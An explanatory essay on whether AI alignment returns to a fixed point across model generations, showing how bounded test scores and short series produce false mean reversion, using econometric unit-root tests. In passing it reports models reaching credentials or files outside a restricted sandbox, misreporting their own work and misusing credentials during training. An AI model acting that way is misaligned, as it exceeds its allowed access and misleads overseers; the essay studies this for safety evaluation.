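# How bounded scoring scales make alignment appear to return to a fixed point

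## Random walks, basins of attraction and how alignment is scored

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so part of the problem is whether a small fault in one system grows, persists or shrinks in later ones. Some researchers expect it to shrink. They think a system that is aligned well enough will help to make the next one at least as well aligned, and that a chain of such systems will return to good behaviour after an error, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Mathematicians call the point where the ball comes to rest a fixed point, and the region from which it returns there a basin of attraction.

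Published test scores for successive models can make a tendency that wanders at random look as if something were pulling it back, because nearly all of these scores have a maximum and a minimum. No model can refuse more than 100% of harmful requests, for example. Near such a limit, a score has room to move in only one direction. Scores that keep returning to the same value are therefore not enough to show that alignment returns to a fixed point.

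### The basin hypothesis

The best-known version of the idea comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses "corrigible" broadly, for a system that helps its overseers find and correct their mistakes in building it, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He argues that most agents would rather build agents that share their own preferences. If such an agent starts with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion to its successors, and the distortion may grow if they copy badly in turn. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can want this before it knows exactly what those preferences are, because even a rough picture of the overseer includes the overseer's wish for that picture to improve. Christiano compares a lineage of such systems to someone walking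 along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. He calls the argument "still not quite right and not at all formal".

The passage's first hypothesis is that corrigible systems return to a fixed point after a distortion. Its second is that other systems keep the distortion or drift further. Drift with no preferred direction is a random walk.

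*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that the basin extends beyond corrigibility, to any capable agent that starts close enough to full alignment. Such an agent could work out for itself, or read in the alignment literature, that it should keep learning what people value. According to the essay, the agent must be willing to revise whatever it uses to choose between actions, and must stay willing after many revisions. It must care what people want while it revises. The revisions must also make net progress without taking the agent out of the basin, which amounts to succeeding at a large research project.

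*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that overseers may hold distorted preferences, so a system that converges on its overseer's preferences need not converge on anything good. One reader replied that builders would have to aim every system at the same abstract target, what people would value after more reflection, and that builders who worked only from their current best guess would be "doing a random walk".

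In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects to the engineering picture behind the basin idea. He compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can quickly find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but most of the difficulty comes from differences between lake and ocean, which more lake tests can't reveal. With AI, the easiest repair is to train against examples of the bad behaviour, which removes the behaviour without showing whether its cause is also gone. Gillen thinks help from the AI doesn't change this much, because the system, like its developers, can only speculate about its future flaws. When a reader asked whether a system might notice a flaw as it emerges and report it, Gillen granted that this could happen, but thought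 most cases would be more abrupt.

It is hard to settle this dispute with test scores because both sides expect much the same curve, in which scores improve and then level off. They would level off because the lineage has come to rest if Christiano is right, or because the tests can detect nothing further if Gillen is right.

Models already help produce their successors. METR, which evaluates advanced models, estimated in late 2026 that AI speeds up AI research and development at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, as thezvi reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, screened the new model's training episodes for cheating and that Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft of the alignment assessment. Human engineers still decide what to fix, so any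 return in the published scores reflects both their corrections and whatever the models contribute.

### From the metaphor to a regression

Let y be the number someone records for a model, and t the model's place in its lineage, the chain in which each generation helps to produce the next. The simplest equation for a basin makes the expected change depend on the current level:

yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = a − k·yₜ + εₜ

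Here a and k are constants and ε is noise with mean zero. The expected change is zero where y equals a/k, so a/k is the fixed point. Because a − k·y equals k times the gap between the fixed point and y, k is the share of a deviation that disappears in one generation, called the contraction rate. The share that remains, ρ = 1 − k, is the retention. If k is 0.25, the fixed point is 80 and a model scores 60, the next three generations should score about 65, 69 and 72. Half of the original gap is gone after roughly two and a half generations.

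When k = 0, the expected change in y does not depend on its current level. If a is also zero, y is a random walk. Its next step has mean zero, and errors accumulate instead of fading. For steps of typical size σ, y is typically σ√t from its starting point after t generations. If k is zero but a is not, y has a trend, with a constant average change of μ per generation. If k is negative, each deviation leads to a larger one.

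The equation simplifies the hypothesis by applying a pull toward the fixed point at any distance. A basin of attraction has edges, and Christiano expects a return only while errors stay too small to destroy corrigibility itself.

To estimate a and k, an analyst plots each change against the level it started from and fits a straight line by least squares. The line's slope is −k and its intercept is a. For example, suppose five generations have the values 2, 4, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale with no limits. The starting levels are 2, 4, 5 and 5, which average 4. The changes are +2, +1, 0 and +1, which average 1. Multiplying each starting level's distance from 4 by the change that followed gives products that add up to −4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = −3. The squared distances add up to 6. The slope is therefore −3/6 = −0.5, so k is 0.5. The fitted line passes through the two averages, so a = 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the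 fixed point is a/k = 3/0.5 = 6.

Taken at face value, the result means that half of every deviation disappears per generation and that the lineage has just reached its fixed point. But a steady trend of one unit per generation, with a little noise, could easily produce the same five numbers. Five generations later, the expected value is 6 under the first interpretation and 11 under the second.

### The trait and the score

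The basin hypothesis is about a disposition, and a test result is only an indication of it. This disposition is the latent trait, θ, which the test is meant to measure and whose scale has no upper or lower limit. The test produces a bounded score, y. The response function gives the expected score for each value of θ.

When the score is plotted against the trait, the curve is almost flat near 0%, climbs through the middle and flattens again near 100%. In the logistic form that statisticians often use, a trait of 0 gives a score of 50%, a trait of 2 gives 88% and a trait of 4 gives 98%. The first two units of improvement therefore add 38 points, and the next two add 10. If the score counts misbehaviour, the curve falls instead of rising, and better models cluster near 0%.

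Here, the ceiling and floor are the highest and lowest scores that models can reach in practice, which may be some way inside the 0–100% range. A test is saturated when models score so close to either limit that it barely distinguishes between them.

The response function depends on the test and its conditions as much as on the model. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same harmful requests twice, with identical weights. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model), 94.67% of its responses were harmless, the lowest figure among the five models compared. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer chat service, the figure was 99.53%, within 0.01 percentage points of the best. A regression on scores therefore estimates a k that mixes the movement of the trait with the shape of the response function, and it cannot separate the two.

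### What the published scores are

The most familiar alignment score is the share of test prompts on which a model refuses or otherwise responds safely. The 94.67% above is one such score, from prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the other four models scored between 96.34% and 97.09% under the same conditions. The maximum is 100%, but the practical limit may be lower because Anthropic graded conservatively and marked down many responses that actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The companion test measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and Fable 5.1 scored 0% without a system prompt, so no later model can improve on its score.

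OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates even closer to the limit. When outsiders hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading, the share of attacks it withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a gain of 3.56 points, but it cut the failure rate about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Later models can improve on this score by at most 0.21 points. On a related test, in which users try to override the developer's instructions, the score was 99.99%.

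A second kind is the judge rating, in which one model reads transcripts of another model's behaviour and marks qualities such as honesty or cooperation with misuse, commonly from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. The limits are the ends of the scale. A transcript with no misbehaviour already earns the best mark, so two models that behave well in every scenario tie, even if they might act very differently in a harsher one. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit uses such ratings. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, and in September it found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. A pull towards a fixed point would produce a dip after a high, but a random walk would also produce one half the time.

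Classifiers estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a transcript contains some behaviour. Developers often apply a cut-off and publish the share of transcripts flagged. One classifier that Anthropic ran over its training episodes checks for models misreporting their own work. It flagged 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's. Another checks for misuse of credentials. On a fixed set of older training environments, it flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes and none of Mythos 5.1's. Both classifiers flag only clear-cut cases, so the count can reach zero while milder misconduct continues. Over its full training mix, which includes newer environments, Mythos 5.1 had a credential-misuse rate of 0.43%, so the zero reflected the older environments at least as much as the model.

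A regression of change on level also needs the same test throughout, and few long series use a single test. OpenAI replaced its standard safety tests once they had become "relatively saturated", built the new ones around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, a variant of the previous frontier model used to run each audit, so the judge also changed with every generation. However, the summary reports that scores followed the same trends when Anthropic tried two different models as the judge.

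### Short series exaggerate the pull

Even on a perfect scale with no limits, the regression would find a pull in short series that have none. A small example shows how large the effect is. A lineage that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one unit per generation on the toss of a fair coin is a pure random walk, with k = 0. Five generations give four steps, so there are 16 equally likely paths. The table lists the eight that begin with a step up. The other eight are their mirror images and give the same estimates.

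| Steps | Level before each step | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| + + + − | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 |
| + + − + | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| + + − − | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| + − + + | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| + − + − | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| + − − + | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| + − − − | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 |

The average estimate of k is 0.825, so a series generated by coin flips appears to lose more than four fifths of each deviation per generation. Twelve of the 16 paths give a k of 0.6 or more, and none gives a k below zero. The earlier series of 2, 4, 5, 5 and 6 has an estimate of 0.5, which is less pull than coin flips show on average.

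This happens because the regression measures "high" and "low" relative to the series' own average. A peak inside the record is by definition followed by a fall, and a trough by a rise. These turning points make up most of the data in a short series but only a small part in a long one.

By a standard approximation, the estimate of ρ is too low by about (1 + 3ρ)/T, where T is the number of steps. For a random walk ρ is 1, so over ten steps the error is about 0.4, and a lineage with no pull seems to lose two fifths of each deviation at every step. The formula is rough for very short series and for ρ near 1 (for the four coin tosses it gives 1.0, while the exact error is 0.825), but the size is about right. The bias also exaggerates a real pull. Over ten steps, a lineage that retains half of each deviation will seem to retain about a quarter. Reducing the error for a random walk to 0.05 takes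 80 steps.

The effect of a bounded scale on the estimate comes on top of this. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, with tasks that mostly cannot be solved from inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because the two falls, of 18 and 17.9 points, are almost equal, they give an estimate of k that is practically zero. But the next model can improve by 3.1 points at most, and adding any score from 0 to 100% for it to the regression raises the estimate of k to at least 0.41. Apart from pushing copies of a model off their usual level and following their successors, what observations could show whether there is any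 pull at all?

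## Hard ceilings and floors

Economists have long had to ask whether a series is really pulled back toward a fixed point or only appears to be because it is bounded. Unemployment rates cannot fall below zero, for example, and governments keep some exchange rates inside a band. Economists work out how much apparent pull a limit produces on its own, then check whether the series shows more than that. A hard limit is the easiest to analyse because it has no effect until a value reaches it. Most alignment scores flatten gradually as they near 100%, but a hard limit is enough to create a false pull, and fairly simple arithmetic gives its size.

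### Clipped scores and confined traits

A score is clipped when a ceiling limits only the score and the trait can keep increasing beyond it. For example, a model that refuses all 500 harmful requests on a test may still become harder to manipulate, but its score stays at 100%. If the limit applies to the trait itself, the trait is confined. Unemployment has a floor of this kind, because the actual rate cannot fall below 0%.

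The same steps give different results in the two cases. Suppose a trait starts at 96, the ceiling is 100, and the next five steps are +6, +3, −2, −4 and +1.

| | Start | +6 | +3 | −2 | −4 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait with no limit | 96 | 102 | 105 | 103 | 99 | 100 |
| Clipped score | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Confined trait | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 95 |

Clipping limits only the score, so the trait still rises five points above the ceiling. The two falls that follow total six points but lower the score by only one. Confinement stops the trait itself at the ceiling, so the same two falls lower the score to 94. Only clipping therefore hides movement beyond the ceiling, because a confined trait never moves beyond it.

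*The Local to Unity Dynamic Tobit Model* (Bykhovskaya and Duffy, 2022) contrasts two models of a series that cannot fall below zero. In the "latent" model, an unobserved series moves freely, and the observer sees zero whenever it is negative. In the "censored" model, each value depends on the last observed values, so how far the series would have fallen below zero has no effect on later values. For interest rates near zero, the censored model is right if people respond only to the actual rate, but not if they also respond to a "shadow rate", the rate that would apply without the floor.

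In a lineage of AI models, whether clipping or confinement occurs depends on what one generation passes to the next. If a successor inherits the whole disposition, including the part that no test measures, the score is clipped. If developers train each model afresh and stop as soon as it passes the test, no surplus builds up, and confinement describes the result better. Clipping is probably more common, because a fixed set of prompts limits what a test can measure but doesn't limit the model.

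### One step below the ceiling

If a trait follows a random walk with normally distributed steps of typical size σ and is a distance d below the ceiling, a step smaller than d changes the score by its full amount, but a larger step raises it by only d. The expected change in the score is therefore the average step, which is zero, minus the average amount by which steps overshoot the ceiling.

To find the average overshoot, write the step as σz, where z is a standard normal variable, and add up σz − d over all the steps that are large enough, weighting each by its probability. Large enough means z > d/σ. The σz part adds up to σφ(d/σ), where φ is the normal density. The d part adds up to d times the probability of overshooting, which is 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. So

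expected change = −σ[φ(d/σ) − (d/σ)(1 − Φ(d/σ))]

At the ceiling (d = 0), the expected change is about −0.40σ. It is −0.08σ one typical step below the ceiling and −0.01σ two steps below. If models typically change by 5 points per generation, a model at 100% should lose 2 points on average, a model at 95% should lose 0.4 and a model at 90% should lose 0.04. The whole effect comes from the scale cutting upward steps short, and nothing pulls on the trait at any of these levels.

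A floor works the same way in reverse. The rate of outside access in Anthropic's weakened sandbox fell to 3.1% in two drops of about 18 points each. If the underlying tendency is a random walk with steps of that typical size, the rate is only 0.17 steps above the floor, and the formula gives an expected rise of about 5.7 points. A directionless process would therefore bring the rate back up to about 9% on average, but someone who saw that rise might conclude that the rate was returning to its normal level, or that the new model was a lapse.

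The formula holds for both clipped scores and confined traits, because the two differ only after the ceiling has stopped a step. In a very short series, the difference may not show. For the lineage that moves on four coin tosses, a ceiling one unit above the starting point raises the average estimate of k from 0.825 to 0.996 in both cases.

### Far above the ceiling

With a clipped score, the trait may be well above the ceiling, and this creates the opposite illusion. If the trait is a distance e above the ceiling, the score can't rise, and it falls only if the next step is downward and larger than e. The formula for the expected change is the same as before, with e in place of d, so the false pull is strongest at the ceiling and fades on both sides. The expected fall is 0.01σ at two steps above the ceiling and practically zero at five.

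A lineage that starts five steps above the ceiling has about a 90% chance of scoring exactly the maximum for ten generations in a row, even though its trait will typically have drifted about three steps from where it began. Its scores would look stable, as if the lineage had settled at a fixed point. A regression can't estimate a slope from these scores, because every level is the same and every change is zero. If the successors of Claude Fable 5.1 match its 0% refusal rate on harmless requests, that will be very weak evidence that the tendency behind the score is steady.

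Clipping can also hide real reversion or make it look stronger than it is. Suppose that the fixed point is 110, that half of each deviation disappears per generation and that the trait starts at 130. The next three values are 120, 115 and 112.5, as the basin hypothesis predicts, but the score is 100 throughout. If something then knocks the same lineage down to 90, the trait recovers to 100 and then to 105, while the score goes from 90 to 100 and stays there. An analyst would see complete recovery in one generation to a fixed point of 100, when the true fixed point is 110 and the true contraction rate is 0.5, so the pull would look twice as strong as it is.

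A ceiling of 100 can also hide decay. A trait that starts at 120 and loses 5 points per generation gives five scores of 100 in a row. The first visible drop, to 95, comes after the trait has lost 25 points.

### A pull that longer series do not remove

The false pull from fixed limits on both sides does not shrink as the series grows, unlike the error from short series. For example, suppose a random walk on five levels, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, moves up or down one level on each coin toss and stays put when a toss would take it past either end. In the long run it spends a fifth of its time on each level. The expected change is zero on the three middle levels, −½ at the top, where half the tosses have no effect and the rest move it down, and +½ at the bottom.

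The regression compares these changes with the levels they started from. Multiplying each level by its expected change gives −1 at the top, −1 at the bottom and 0 elsewhere, an average of −0.4. The squared levels average 2, so the slope is −0.4/2 = −0.2, and k is 0.2. Using a million generations would make the estimate more precise but would not move it toward zero. For n levels, k = 6/(n(n + 1)), so the false pull shrinks as the range widens, to about 0.055 for ten levels and 0.014 for twenty, but it disappears only if the range is infinite.

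A fitted line also wrongly implies a pull toward the middle that acts everywhere and grows steadily with distance, when the actual process has no pull at three of the five levels. With enough data, an analyst could see this by plotting the average change at each level.

In *Nearly unbiased estimation of autoregressive models for bounded near-integrated stochastic processes*, Carrion-i-Silvestre, Gadea and Montañés used simulations to measure the error in estimated retention. For each of several settings, they generated 1,000 series of 200 steps, all held between limits. Some were pure random walks and others had a real pull. The ordinary estimate of retention was too low, and the error grew as the limits moved closer together. It was worst for series with little or no real pull. Standard corrections for short-series error helped, but they generally removed only a small part of the error when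 they ignored the limits. The paper therefore adapts two of these corrections to account for the limits. One of them simulates series that stay within the limits and looks for the retention that would typically produce the observed estimate.

### Cavaliere's bounded random walks

In *Limited time series with a unit root*, a 2003 working paper published in *Econometric Theory* in 2005, Giuseppe Cavaliere noted that researchers usually rejected the random-walk hypothesis for series with limits, such as unemployment and interest rates, and rarely rejected it for series without them. Series with limits may really revert more often, or the limits may have made the tests reject the hypothesis wrongly.

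These are unit-root tests, which start from the hypothesis that a series is a random walk. (The "unit root" is a retention ρ of exactly 1.) The most common kind regresses change on level, much like the regression for a lineage of models, and divides the slope by its standard error to get a t statistic. A strongly negative t statistic counts as evidence of mean reversion. The 5% critical value is the threshold that only 5% of random walks cross by chance, which is the test's nominal false-alarm rate.

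Cavaliere's process is a random walk within limits. Each value equals the previous value plus a random step, with a correction whenever the step would cross a limit. In his theory, the correction can hold the value at the limit, bounce it back into the range, or allow only steps that fit within the range. These methods give the same results in long series, provided that the corrections are not too large.

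A little algebra shows why limits push the estimate towards reversion. Let X be the distance of the series from its starting value, and ΔX the change at each step. Each new squared distance equals the old squared distance, plus 2·X·ΔX, plus (ΔX)². Adding this up over all T steps and rearranging gives the estimated contraction rate for a line without an intercept:

estimated k = [sum of (ΔX)² − (final X)²] / [2 × sum of X²]

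The first sum is close to Tσ², so the estimate shows a pull unless the series ends further than σ√T from where it began. An unlimited random walk ends that far away about 32% of the time. If both limits lie within σ√T of the start, the series can't get that far, so in a long series practically every estimate shows a pull. Narrow limits also keep the values of X small, which shrinks the denominator and makes the false pull larger.

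The effect of a limit depends on its distance from the starting score divided by σ√T, the distance a random walk typically covers in T steps of typical size σ. The same ceiling therefore has a larger effect on a longer lineage. With steps of 5 points and a starting score 20 points below the ceiling, the ratio is 2 after four steps, 1 after 16 and 0.5 after 64.

Cavaliere calls the resulting distribution of estimates the "bounded unit root distribution". Its formula is the one above with everything divided by σ²T or σ²T², and with the random walk replaced by its continuous counterpart, a Brownian motion that cannot leave the range. The limits affect the distribution only through their two ratios. As both ratios grow, it approaches the ordinary unit root distribution. He simulated it 50,000 times for each setting to obtain corrected critical values. The table gives some of his 5% critical values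 for the t statistic with a limit on one side only.

| Starting distance from the limit, divided by σ√T | Levels measured from the first value | Levels measured from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.95 | −3.79 |
| 0.1 | −2.80 | −3.65 |
| 0.2 | −3.43 | −3.58 |
| 0.3 | −2.95 | −3.49 |
| 0.5 | −2.18 | −3.31 |
| 1 | −1.95 | −3.00 |
| 2 | −1.95 | −2.87 |
| No limit | −1.95 | −2.86 |

The top left entry is correct, though it looks like a mistake. A random walk that starts on a floor and can't go below it behaves like an ordinary random walk with its negative half folded upwards. The formula for k contains only squares of X, which folding doesn't change, so the critical value stays the same.

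Subtracting the average breaks this symmetry and makes starting at the limit the worst case. The right-hand column applies to lineages, because the regression that estimates both a and k measures levels relative to their average. Many published series start close to the ceiling, where the correction is largest.

### Unemployment and exchange rates

Cavaliere applied the theory to the monthly unemployment rate of adult men in the United States from January 1948 to August 1999. The ordinary test narrowly rejected a random walk. The t statistic was −2.02 against a critical value of −1.95 with the series measured from its first value, and −2.96 against −2.86 with the mean removed.

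Over these 620 months, a random walk with steps as large as those in the data would typically travel about nine percentage points. The series began about three points above zero, so the ratio of its starting distance from the limit to that typical travel was about 0.325 for the lower limit. The ratio was above 10 for the upper limit of 100%, so the upper limit was irrelevant. With a floor that close, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of about 28.5%, or 13.8% with the mean removed.

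The corrected critical value is −2.80 for levels measured from the first value and below −3.4 with the mean removed. Neither statistic reaches its threshold, so the tests no longer reject a random walk. Cavaliere also considered that the effective floor might lie above zero, since some unemployment exists even in good times. A floor at 1.9% moved the critical values further from zero, to −2.99 and −3.58, so the tests still did not reject a random walk. A random walk with a floor could therefore easily have produced the reversion in the data, although these results don't prove that male unemployment was a random walk.

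Cavaliere's other application gave mixed results, which makes it more informative. Between January 1987 and January 1993, several European governments kept their currencies within 2.25% of a central rate against the German mark. The band alone could have caused the exchange rates to revert, but economists had often read a rejection of the random walk as a sign that central banks were steering the currency inside the band, or that economic conditions were drawing it back. He tested daily rates for four currencies after removing the mean.

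| Currency | t statistic | Ordinary critical value | Corrected critical value | Nearer limit, divided by σ√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish krone | −2.65 | −2.86 | −3.61 | 0.40 |
| French franc | −3.24 | −2.86 | −3.59 | 0.32 |
| Irish pound | −4.01 | −2.86 | −3.61 | 0.34 |
| Dutch guilder | −3.24 | −2.86 | −2.87 | 2.10 |

The ordinary test found reversion in the franc, the pound and the guilder. After the correction, the band alone could explain the franc's reversion, but not the pound's or the guilder's. The krone showed no significant reversion on either test.

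The franc and the guilder have almost the same t statistic, but only the guilder's is evidence of a real pull. The guilder moved so little from day to day that a random walk with its step size would rarely have reached the edge of the band in six years, so the band can't account for its reversion. The franc moved more and started closer to an edge, so its reversion could come from the band alone. In the same way, two alignment scores can show the same apparent pull while only one of them gives any evidence of a real one. To tell which, readers need the typical step size and the distance to the limit as well as the regression.

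Governments chose to defend the exchange-rate band, whereas the floor under unemployment follows from what the rate measures. Lineages of models may also have defended limits. If a developer releases no model that scores below 95% on a safety test, the published scores have a floor at 95%, and they will seem to recover when they get close to it even if nothing in the models favours recovery. The return is real in the sense that models below the threshold aren't released, but the release rule causes it, and it would end if the developer dropped the rule.

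A successful rejection also doesn't identify the cause of the reversion. The guilder's reversion must have come from something other than the edges of the band, but the test can't show whether that was central banks, economic conditions or both. Similarly, it can't distinguish a lineage's own tendency to revert from the effect of its engineers' repairs.

### Running the corrected test

Suppose a lineage has 65 tested generations, and so 64 steps, and its first score is 90%. Cavaliere's procedure would go as follows.

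1. Set the limits from knowledge of the test, here 0% and 100%. If the practical ceiling is uncertain, try every plausible value and keep the most demanding critical value. For unemployment this gave −3.46, or −3.66 with the mean removed.
2. Estimate σ from the changes. Suppose it is 2.5 points. If successive changes are correlated, use the long-run standard deviation, which allows for the way such changes reinforce or cancel each other.
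3. Divide the distance from the first score to each limit by σ√T, which is 2.5 × 8 = 20 points. The ceiling is 10/20 = 0.5 away. The floor is 90/20 = 4.5 away and has no practical effect.
4. Simulate many random walks that start at the same point and stay within the same limits. Calculate the t statistic for each, and find the value that only 5% of them fall below. For a ratio of 0.5 with the mean removed, it is −3.31.
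5. Calculate the t statistic for the real series and reject a random walk only if it is below that value. A result of −3.1 would pass the ordinary test, with its threshold of −2.86, and fail the corrected one.

No published lineage of AI models is close to 65 generations long, and Cavaliere's critical values come from a theory of long series, which he checked on series of 50 steps or more. At 50 steps, with limits at 0.3 on both sides, the corrected t test still had a false-alarm rate of 26.6% when he measured levels from the first value. With the mean removed, the rate was a tolerable 7.3%. For a lineage of ten models, it would be safer to simulate random walks of exactly ten values than to rely on the published tables. This would also correct for the short-series error, because it affects the simulated walks as much as the real series.

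*Testing for unit roots in bounded time series* (Cavaliere and Xu, 2014) improved on the method with two groups of tests. One builds on the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which adds recent changes in the series to the regression so that correlation between them doesn't distort the result. The other adapts the "M" tests of Serena Ng and Pierre Perron, which are designed to limit false alarms without losing too much power. Both groups use simulated critical values that take the limits into account. In the paper's simulations, the new tests did better than Cavaliere's original ones.

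Alkhalaf (2026) provides them in *boundedur*, a free package for the statistical language R. The package handles a lower limit alone or limits on both sides, so for a score with only a ceiling, the user would enter the failure rate instead, which turns the ceiling into a floor.

### What the correction costs

A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but also detects fewer real cases. Cavaliere found that tests for a random walk within limits are less powerful than ordinary tests on series without limits, and that they lose power as the limits narrow. When the limits are equally far away on both sides and the mean is removed, the corrected test may have no power against a weak pull, meaning it detects the pull no more often than it raises a false alarm. On five levels, for example, the limits alone already give a k of 0.2, so a slight extra tendency towards the middle changes the series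 very little and is hard to detect.

A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence against a basin, particularly when the scores cover a narrow range. The basin's shape also matters. *Stationary Processes That Look Like Random Walks* (2002) constructs processes that stay within limits and settle into a stable long-run pattern, although their paths are almost indistinguishable from random walks. A basin with a wide flat floor and steep sides might behave this way. Christiano's image of a walker at the bottom of a ravine would fit this shape if the bottom were broad, and a test on the walker's ordinary steps would then detect no pull from the sides.

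The kind of ceiling a lineage has also matters. Cavaliere's theory describes a confined trait, and a clipped score tends to stay at its maximum for longer than a confined trait does.

Suppose that a score has just reached the ceiling. A confined trait has an even chance of leaving the ceiling at each step, so the probability that the next five models all score the maximum is 1/32, or about 3%. If the score is clipped, the trait can move above the ceiling, and the score stays at the maximum until the trait falls back below it. The probability of five more maximum scores is then at least 25%, by a standard result for random walks. The probability of ten more is 0.1% for a confined trait and at least 18% for a clipped score. Long runs at the maximum are therefore a sign of clipping, though a real pull towards a point above the ceiling would also produce them.

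Those runs also weaken the correction. Every step hidden above the ceiling is recorded as a change of zero, which lowers the estimate of σ. If the trait spends half its time above the ceiling, the estimate is about 30% too low. The ceiling then appears about 40% further away, in units of σ√T, than it is, so the test corrects for it too little.

An analyst could instead simulate unbounded random walks and clip their scores, which would match the situation better. But the simulated walks need a starting point, and a first score of 100% fits a trait one point above the ceiling as well as a trait 20 points above it. The scores don't show how far above the ceiling the trait started until it falls back below, so analysts who model the hidden trait try to estimate the starting point from other evidence.

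## Scores that flatten gradually near their limits

Few alignment tests have the sharp ceiling that Cavaliere's theory assumes. Most mix easy and hard prompts, and an improving model runs out of the easy ones first, so its score follows something like the logistic curve:

y = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

The curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so it doesn't cut steps short as a hard ceiling does. But when the trait θ follows a random walk, the scores still tend on average to move back towards a fixed value, which on this curve is 50% wherever the trait started.

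### Equal steps in the trait, unequal steps in the score

The table shows what happens to five scores when the trait rises or falls by 0.5.

| Starting score | After a rise of 0.5 in θ | After a fall of 0.5 in θ | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 6.3% | +0.9 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0 |
| 70% | 79.4% | 58.6% | −1.0 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 84.5% | −0.9 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 98.4% | −0.1 |

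At 90%, the curve is flatter above the model's score than below it, so the step up adds 3.7 points and the step down subtracts 5.5. Both steps are equally likely, so the score falls by 0.9 points on average even though the model's trait has no tendency to fall. At 10%, the curve is steeper above the score than below it, so the score rises on average.

A second-order expansion turns this into a formula. For a small step Δθ, the change in the score is approximately

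Δy ≈ y′·Δθ + ½·y″·(Δθ)²

Here y′ is the slope of the curve and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For the logistic curve the slope is y(1 − y), and differentiating again gives y″ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2y). In a random walk the average of Δθ is zero, so the slope term disappears. The average of (Δθ)² is σ², so the curvature term remains:

expected change in y ≈ ½σ²·y(1 − y)(1 − 2y)

The factor 1 − 2y is negative above 0.5 and positive below it, so the expected change is towards 0.5 from either side. In *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, Daunizeau (2017) derives the same expression for the average of a logistic curve over a normally distributed variable.

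For σ = 0.5 and y = 0.9, the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.09 × (−0.8) = −0.009, a drop of 0.9 points per generation on a 100-point scale.

If the score is 0.5 + d, with d small, then y(1 − y) is close to ¼ and 1 − 2y equals −2d, so the expected change is about −σ²d/4. The false contraction rate is therefore σ²/4. With σ = 0.5, this rate is 0.0625, so about 94% of a deviation is retained each generation. At that retention, half of any deviation would be gone after roughly eleven generations. An analyst with enough data near the midpoint could report that half-life even though nothing pulls on θ.

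When scores flatten gradually, the false pull is strongest at 79% and 21%, rather than at the limit as it is under a hard ceiling. For σ = 0.5, it peaks at 1.2 points per generation and fades to zero at 0% and 100%. Many published scores are above 79%, where the expected loss shrinks as the score rises. A model at 80% should lose 1.2 points on average, and a model at 99% only 0.1. A straight line fitted to many such models would therefore have a negative k, as if small shortfalls from 100% tended to grow. So gradual flattening doesn't by itself explain an apparent pull among high-scoring models.

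In short records, the curve also affects the estimate of k less than the short-series error does. If the coin-toss lineage starts at a trait of 2, the curve raises the average estimate only from 0.825 to 0.875, whereas the hard ceiling gives an average of 0.996.

### How small the steps must be

The expansion ignores terms beyond the square of the step, so it needs checking against exact averages. Numerical integration computes these by finding the exact score for closely spaced steps and weighting each score by the step's probability. For normally distributed steps with σ = 0.5, it gives an expected change of −0.0089 at 90%, compared with −0.0090 from the formula. Near the midpoint, the exact retention is 0.944 instead of 0.9375, which raises the implied half-life from eleven generations to twelve.

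*Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026) gives numerically integrated averages for a trait of 1, where the score is 73.11%. With σ = 0.316, the average score after one step is 72.67%, and the expansion gives 72.65%. With σ = 1, the average is 69.67%, but the expansion gives 68.56%, which overstates the fall by about a third.

The approximation is inaccurate for larger steps. Daunizeau shows that when the variance is large, the approximate average no longer rises steadily with the trait. With σ = 3, for example, the formula takes a score of 80% down to 37%, below the midpoint, while the true average is about 66%.

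### The fixed point belongs to the test

So far the score has been 50% at a trait of zero. In general a test has a difficulty b, the trait level at which a model scores 50%, and the curve becomes

y = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Changing b shifts the curve sideways without altering its shape. The false fixed point stays at a score of 50%, so it moves to θ = b on the trait scale.

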